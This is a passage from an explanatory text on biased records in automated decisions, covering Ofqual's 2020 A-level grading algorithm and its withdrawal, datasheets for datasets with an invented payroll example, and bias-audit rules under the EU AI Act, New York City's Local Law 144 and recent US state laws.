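Three or four past students are a poor guide to the next three or four, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for small classes. It measured size by an average that gives more weight to the smaller number:

size = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ students this year + 1 ÷ students in earlier years)

If the size was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, Ofqual used only the statistical method. Between 5 and 15, Ofqual blended the two distributions, giving the teachers' grades a weight of (15 − size) ÷ 10. A class of 8 with 24 earlier students had a size of 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30 percent. If Amira had been one of three students, with nine in earlier years, the size would have been 4.5 and she would have kept her A*.

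The exception affected some subjects far more than others. In maths, 9 percent of schools had few enough students to receive the teachers' grades outright, compared with 70 percent in German. The share of entries with an A or above rose from 2019 by 0.8 percentage points in maths and 13.3 in German.

Ofqual could have cancelled out this generosity by marking larger classes down further. It decided against this because students in larger classes would then have got lower grades than their schools' records justified. But those students were still at a disadvantage when they competed with students from small classes for places.

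### Whose grades fell

The calculated grade was lower than the teacher's for 39.1 percent of A-level entries, or about 281,000. The difference was one grade for 35.6 percent of entries and two or more for 3.5 percent. Only 2.2 percent got a higher grade than their teacher had given. Even so, the overall results were better than in 2019, and Ofqual reported how the share of A grades or above changed at different types of school:

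| Type of school | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Change from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 45.8% | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 21.3% | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 24.9% | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 37.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form or further education college | 21.6% | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Ofqual said that such changes also vary in size in a normal year. But in 2019 the changes for these five types had all been between −1.9 and −1.1 points, a much narrower range. The exception for small classes is a likely cause. Private schools tend to have smaller A-level classes and to enter more students for subjects such as Latin, while a large college may have a hundred students in one subject. The rule about class size had a sound statistical justification, and it could produce this result without anyone at Ofqual favouring private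 schools.

### Testing the method on 2019

Since nobody could know what grades the students of 2020 would have got in their exams, Ofqual tested its method by predicting the grades of 2019 from earlier years' data. The predicted grade was exactly right for 68 percent of students in history, 61 percent in maths, 50 percent in French and 42 percent in German.

Ofqual put more emphasis on how often the prediction was within one grade, which was more than 90 percent of the time in 51 of 55 subjects. That count excludes schools with fewer than ten students in the subject, and it falls to 41 when they are included. Excluding them is defensible because many would receive teachers' grades instead, but Ofqual could not test the accuracy of those grades.

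The test had a more serious weakness. Schools had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual used the order of the students' real exam marks. This gave the method a perfect ranking, which no teacher could have supplied. In Amira's class, a teacher who ranked the second and third students in the wrong order would have given both of them the wrong grade. The true accuracy in 2020 was probably lower than in the test, but the published figures can't show by how much.

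Ofqual described the method's accuracy as broadly similar to the consistency of examiners' marking in an ordinary year. However, an examiner who disagrees with a senior colleague has at least read the student's answers. Ofqual also called the method's errors unbiased, but errors that cancel out across the country can still consistently favour or harm a particular kind of student. Students like Amira, at schools like hers, would tend to get too low a grade.

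### The equality analysis

Ofqual had considered adjusting grades by sex, ethnicity and social background in case teachers' judgements were prejudiced. It rejected the idea because it couldn't tell which schools had been biased or by how much, and because the adjustment would have moved some students above others whom their teachers had ranked higher. Most respondents to the consultation agreed. Any prejudice in the rankings therefore passed uncorrected into the calculated grades.

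To check for bias, Ofqual compared the gaps between groups of students in the calculated grades with the gaps in 2018 and 2019. In 2019, the share of grades that were A or above was 7.6 percentage points higher for the third of students from the least deprived areas than for the third from the most deprived. In the calculated grades, the gap was 7.3 points. Ofqual found similarly small changes for most other groups and concluded that there was no evidence the process had introduced bias.

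This is reassuring evidence that the method didn't add new bias, but it was designed to reproduce each school's past results, so the gaps were unlikely to change much. The comparison also can't show whether the old gaps were fair.

The gap between boys and girls did change. Among students with similar backgrounds and GCSE results, boys were ahead by 0.16 of a grade in 2018 and 0.11 in 2019, but girls were ahead by 0.01 in the calculated grades of 2020. Ofqual saw this as the continuation of a change that had begun before 2020. But the gap shifted by 0.12 of a grade from 2019 to 2020, more than twice the 0.05 of the year before. A shift like this would be expected if teachers ranked girls higher than exams would have, as German teachers did in their grading. It doesn't show whether the teachers' judgments or the exam results were more accurate.

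### The withdrawal

Students received their calculated A-level grades on 13 August, and protests followed within days. The main objection was that a student could lose a grade, and with it a university place, because of how earlier students at her school had done, and she had no exam in which to prove the prediction wrong.

Critics also said that the method had hit poorer students hardest. Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* reports that students from poorer backgrounds had lost more grades of C or above, relative to their teachers' estimates, than better-off students had. Ofqual replied in *Annex Q* (2020) that better-off students had lost more at A and A*. Both statements were true, and they match the earlier research on predicted grades that Ofqual had reviewed, in which teachers overestimated disadvantaged students more than others overall,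 but less among high achievers. The larger cuts may therefore have corrected larger overestimates on average, but they could still be wrong for a student whose teacher had estimated her grade accurately.

On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way. Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021) explains that the public did not have confidence in the calculated grades. Students instead received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). GCSE results, due three days later, followed the same rule.

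The share of A-level entries graded A or above therefore rose from 27.6 percent under the calculated grades to at least the 37.7 percent that teachers had given, one and a half times the 2019 share. About 16,000 entries kept a calculated grade that was higher than the teacher's. TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* (2021) reports that about two-thirds of students had at least one A-level grade raised.

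Taking the higher of two uncertain grades guarantees inflation, because it keeps errors that raise a grade and removes most of those that lower one. It can still be reasonable if an undeserved low grade does more harm than an undeserved high one. Ofqual had written that giving many students too low a grade would have far more serious consequences. But the higher grades also put some students at a disadvantage. Students from 2019 had to compete for places and jobs with people who had been graded more generously, and students from schools that had graded cautiously benefited less than those from generous schools.

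### What later evaluations found

Most of the later research came from Ofqual or its partners in government. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) compared the teachers' grades with earlier exam results. The teachers' grades averaged about half a grade higher, and schools with weaker past results gained the most. Most relationships between grades and students' characteristics stayed the same, although the gap between boys and girls at A level changed.

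The gains at weaker schools may have come from more optimistic teachers, or from students like Amira whom past results would have held back. Without exams, nobody can tell these explanations apart.

Ofqual also found no evidence that either set of grades had systematically disadvantaged poorer students or those with protected characteristics. Its summary, reproduced in FE News' *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020), adds that the calculated grades would have kept the gaps between groups closer to those of earlier years. However, according to TeachingTimes' *Student level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020), 6,300 GCSE entries, mostly from private schools, may have received grades that were much too high.

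These findings support the calculated grades if the aim was to preserve the pattern of earlier results. They don't show that individual students got the right grade under either system. Exams held that autumn couldn't show this because most of the students who chose to sit them hoped to improve a grade, which is another case of selective labels.

### Other choices

How much to trust each record depended partly on the question. A large school's past results were a better guide than its teachers' optimistic predictions to how many A grades its students would have earned. Teachers were better placed to judge whether a particular student had earned an A, because they had seen her work, which the statistics left out. Ofqual's method estimated the number of A grades at large schools well, but then used such estimates to decide individual students' grades. A developer with two biased records can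 run into the same problem, and combining them is not her only option.

Ofqual arranged exams for the autumn, but they came too late for most students who wanted to start university that year. Postponing all grades until then would have replaced both records with a direct measurement of students' performance, but it would have delayed the university year. The exams would also have favoured students who had been able to keep studying while schools were closed.

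A useful appeal would have allowed someone outside the school to read the student's work. Teachers who answered Ofqual's survey rated mock exams as their best evidence, and many schools therefore had scripts to send. Reviewing all 281,000 lowered entries would have been a huge task, but only about 25,000 had fallen by two grades or more. Starting with those would have caught the largest errors but missed Amira, who could lose her place over a single grade. If students had to apply for a review, those with confident parents would probably have applied more often.

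Ofqual published its accuracy figures by subject, but it could also have reported the uncertainty in each student's grade. In French, where the test had found an exact match only half the time, a certificate could have given a range such as "A to B" instead of a single grade. Universities would still have had to choose among applicants with the same range, perhaps by interview or lottery, but they would have known that the difference between two students might not be real.

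England could have issued no individual grades. Schools would have certified that students had completed their courses, leaving universities and employers to use GCSE results, references or their own tests. Those sources have biases too, and a student applying to five universities might have faced five tests. This option makes most sense when few people need the result immediately. For example, a firm that can't find a sound way to predict its employees' performance can often go without a prediction.

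Ofqual could have used past results to choose which grades to check, rather than to set grades. In a normal year, exam boards check teachers' marking of coursework and correct it where necessary. In 2020, examiners could have looked at samples of students' work from schools whose grades seemed implausibly high given their past results. Amira's A* would have stood out at a school that had never had one, and an examiner could have compared her essays with those of A* students elsewhere. But with almost 5 million GCSE entries, examiners could have checked only a small fraction that summer, and some schools would have had little work to send them.

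## Documenting the data and meeting legal duties

Ofqual published its formula, its accuracy test and its equality analysis, so its critics could identify the steps that had lowered particular students' grades. A developer who can't certify her data as unbiased can make similar scrutiny possible by writing down what she knows about the records and what she decided to do with them.

### What to write down

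In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, Timnit Gebru, Jamie Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document like the data sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. In it, the dataset's creators would answer questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, which uses it suits and who maintains it.

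Salary and grade records need extra detail on a few points:

- who made each judgement, and whether they knew whom they were judging
- the construct the label represents, and which of the five standards of an unbiased record the developer chose
- every test she ran, including those that found nothing
- the assumptions behind any correction
- the groups she did not check
- the uses she rules out

She should list every test because the choice of test can decide the result. At Microsoft, the gap between men and women was 8.6 percent or 2.8 percent depending on which variables the analysis adjusted for, and a reader who saw only one figure would not know the other existed.

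### A data statement for an invented payroll

The invented firm with 100 men and 100 women pays juniors 60,000 and seniors 90,000. Suppose it wants a model that reads the description of a new job and suggests a salary. The developer first asks two outside assessors to read all 200 job descriptions, without names or salaries, and decide which jobs are senior. Her statement might read:

| Question | Answer |
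|---|---|
| What does the file contain? | The salaries of all 200 employees on 1 October 2026. Payroll staff recorded them in order to pay people. |
| Who made the judgements? | Managers decided who became senior and kept no notes of their reasons. The board set the two pay rates. |
| What should the label measure? | The value of each person's work, equally accurately for men and women. |
| What did we test? | Men average 75,000 and women 69,000, with no gap within either level. The assessors found 12 junior women and two junior men doing senior work. They were unsure about four of the 12 women. They agreed with everyone else's level. |
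| What did we correct? | We changed the label to 90,000 for those 14 people and kept the original salaries in a separate column. |
| What does the correction assume? | That the job descriptions are equally complete for men and women. The same managers wrote them, so this may be false. |
| Which groups did we not check? | Ethnic groups and disabled employees, because the firm records neither. |
| Which uses do we rule out? | Ranking applicants, judging performance and setting pay at other firms. To forecast the wage bill, use the original column. |

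A reader can calculate the label bias from these answers. Moving 12 women to the senior rate raises women's average by 12 × 30,000 ÷ 100 = 3,600, and moving two men raises men's average by 600. The label bias is therefore 3,000, half of the original gap. If the four doubtful women do junior work, the label bias is 1,800.

A union representative who thinks managers describe women's jobs too briefly can see that the correction depends on those descriptions, and could ask the assessors to watch some of the employees at work. If the developer had written only that she "checked the file for bias", the representative would have had nothing specific to dispute. In a firm this small, colleagues might guess who the 14 people are, so the developer may have to limit the full statement to people with a reason to see it.

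### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main data duties on developers of "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Employment*, these include tools that rank job applicants and software a ride-hailing platform uses to set drivers' pay. The Commission's *Education and vocational training* also lists software that assesses admission applications or proposes marks that count towards a final grade.

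These duties don't apply to a program that only averages a student's existing marks. They also don't apply to a tool that searches past grades or anonymised hiring records for unusual patterns, provided it doesn't replace or influence the original assessments. A school can therefore use such a tool to check its own grade records without taking on the duties that apply to marking software.

The Commission also doesn't classify a tool that helps candidates tailor their own CVs as high-risk, because the candidate uses it and the employer doesn't control it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that tells applicants what salary to request is probably not high-risk either, even though chatbots have given men and women different salary advice.

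### What Article 10 requires

The current text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to address where the data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, and assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The payroll statement covers most of these points.

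The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The Act's preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, applies this requirement to labels as well.

A salary can be a correct record of pay but a poor measure of the value of the work. A developer therefore has to decide what the label should measure before she can judge whether it is free of errors.

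The phrase "to the best extent possible" means she doesn't have to prove that no bias remains. But Article 10 gives no figure for how much remaining bias is acceptable, so two careful developers could reach different decisions about the same file.

Article 10 draws particular attention to systems whose outputs affect their later inputs. A pay model can easily become one if managers accept its suggestions, because those salaries enter the payroll data used to train next year's model.

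### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A developer can't compare ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them. EU data-protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health, though not sex. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added an Article 4a to the AI Act that allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary. The conditions include:

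- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The developer secures the data and controls who sees them.
- No other party receives or sees them.
- The developer deletes them once she has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- She records why she needed them.

An earlier version of this permission covered only developers of high-risk systems. The new version also covers employers and schools that use those systems, and developers and users of other AI systems, but it doesn't require this wider group to look for bias.

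The conditions on access and deletion protect employees, but they make it harder for an outsider to repeat a test. If the developer deletes the ethnicity column, nobody can check her comparison or try a different adjustment variable, so she should keep her code and her results for each group. Article 4a also doesn't help the invented firm, which never recorded ethnicity.

### When the European duties begin

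The duties for high-risk systems in employment and education were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to the regulation's preamble, the reason was delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. The permission to use sensitive data already applies, so developers can start testing before the deadline.

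A system already on the market or in use by the deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from Article 10 for years. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. In the meantime, employers have other duties, including under discrimination law and the Pay Transparency Directive.

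### New York City's selection-rate audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and information about the audit is public, as the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) explains. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates:

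impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor calculates this ratio for sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Black women, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*. The calculation doesn't require knowing which decisions were correct. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing American guideline, a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

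Suppose one tool screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 110 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.92 |

The combined ratio is 0.55 ÷ 0.60 = 0.92, well above 0.8, although the tool selects far fewer Black applicants for the finance job.

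Calculating the ratio separately for each job would reveal that gap, but it can't show whether the tool chose qualified people. If 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women are qualified, a tool that selects all the qualified men and 60 women at random has a ratio of 1.00, but on average it rejects 24 of the 60 qualified women.

A low ratio doesn't prove illegal discrimination either. Under American law, an employer can defend a low ratio by showing that its selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business.

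Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law* (2023) notes that auditors may leave out a racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as long as they explain why and publish the group's size and selection rate. Among 50,000 applicants, an excluded group could have 900 people, which is enough for a useful comparison.

The law doesn't cover pay, and the four-fifths rule would be a poor test for unequal pay. A firm that pays women 46,000 and men 50,000 for equally valuable work has a ratio of 0.92, which passes the rule's threshold of 0.8.

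### What Stanford researchers found in deployed hiring tools

Pooling hiring records hid real differences between jobs in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022, using records from pymetrics, a supplier of hiring software. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a model then recommended them or didn't.

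For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The label was whether someone already had the job, so any prejudice in the employer's earlier hiring could affect the model.

Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers examined positions separately, 10.6 percent had both a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap. Those positions received about 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3 percent of positions met both conditions, and those positions received about 15 percent of Asian applicants' applications. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some low ratios by chance, so the researchers used a stricter test of significance than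 usual. With the usual test, the percentage of positions that met both conditions for Black applicants would have been 17.6 instead of 10.6.

The researchers had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they can't show how much of the difference was unfair. Only 40 percent of applicants had reported their race. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for Stanford's AI institute, says that these tools increase racial bias, but the researchers did not compare the tools with human recruiters screening the same people.

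The data also showed a pattern that an audit of a single employer would miss. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were not recommended for any of them, more than independent decisions would produce. The researchers contrast this with an experiment in which other economists sent fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, the pattern of rejections was what independent decisions would produce.

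But those economists had designed their applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and every employer may have good reasons to reject a weak one. So the comparison can't show how much of the excess came from employers sharing a supplier.

### State and federal rules in the United States

Colorado had planned to go further than New York City. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and employers to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but on May 14, 2026, before the act took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the new law also drops mandatory impact assessments, after concerns that the state was regulating AI too heavily.

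The new law still covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education and employment, including pay. It requires transparency and documentation and gives rights to the people affected. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

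Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they use AI, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

The federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits two kinds of employment discrimination under Title VII. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a group without sufficient justification. Selection-rate ratios are mainly evidence of disparate impact.

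In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases lower priority (Executive Order 14281). Bommasani and colleagues consider the order's effect on employment policy unclear. It can't repeal Title VII, so rejected applicants can still sue, but they can expect less government help gathering evidence.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has also published voluntary guidance on bias. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) states that it is "not possible to achieve zero risk of bias" in an AI system. It also argues that developers concentrate on statistical problems in data and models and overlook bias from institutions and human judgement.

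Their statement is about AI systems as a whole, including the people who build and use them, rather than each column of data. It is still a good reason to distrust a supplier who promises a bias-free product.

### Do documents and audits make a model fairer?

One criticism of these rules is that they check the procedure, not whether the result is fair. If the job descriptions were biased, a developer could complete the payroll statement honestly and still train her model on salaries that undervalue women's work. She could also choose whichever standard her data already meet.

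The history of pymetrics supports this criticism. The company tried to remove group differences from each model before using it, and outside researchers funded by the company confirmed that it had done so for the seven models they inspected. Bommasani and colleagues still found large differences in many positions. A likely reason is that the applicants differed from the people in the data pymetrics had used to check its models.

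Evidence from New York City suggests that many employers don't even complete the procedure. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that researchers looked for published audits from 391 employers and found 18. The missing audits don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* also reports that many employers lack data on applicants' race and gender.

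DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17.

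Documentation is useful because people can challenge a choice only if they know that somebody made it. At St George's, investigators could prove discrimination because the penalties were written into the program. Researchers at pymetrics had published selection rates pooled across all positions, so Bommasani and colleagues could identify the pooling as the weakness and repeat the calculation for each job.

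They could do so only because pymetrics gave them the records voluntarily. They worry that their findings will discourage other suppliers from sharing data, and they recommend that legislators consider requiring suppliers to give researchers access.

Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documents they need through the authorities that supervise AI systems. Rejected applicants get no direct right to see these documents, but an equality body could use them to dispute the developer's choice of standard. In Colorado, a person who receives a notice under the new law will have to rely on ordinary discrimination law to challenge an unfair result.

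Documentation is therefore most useful when someone independent can check it against the records and enforce a law. The payroll developer can allow that check by keeping both salary columns, the job descriptions and the assessors' notes. If a court or a union later decides that the descriptions undervalued women's work, new assessors can judge the jobs again and calculate a different correction.
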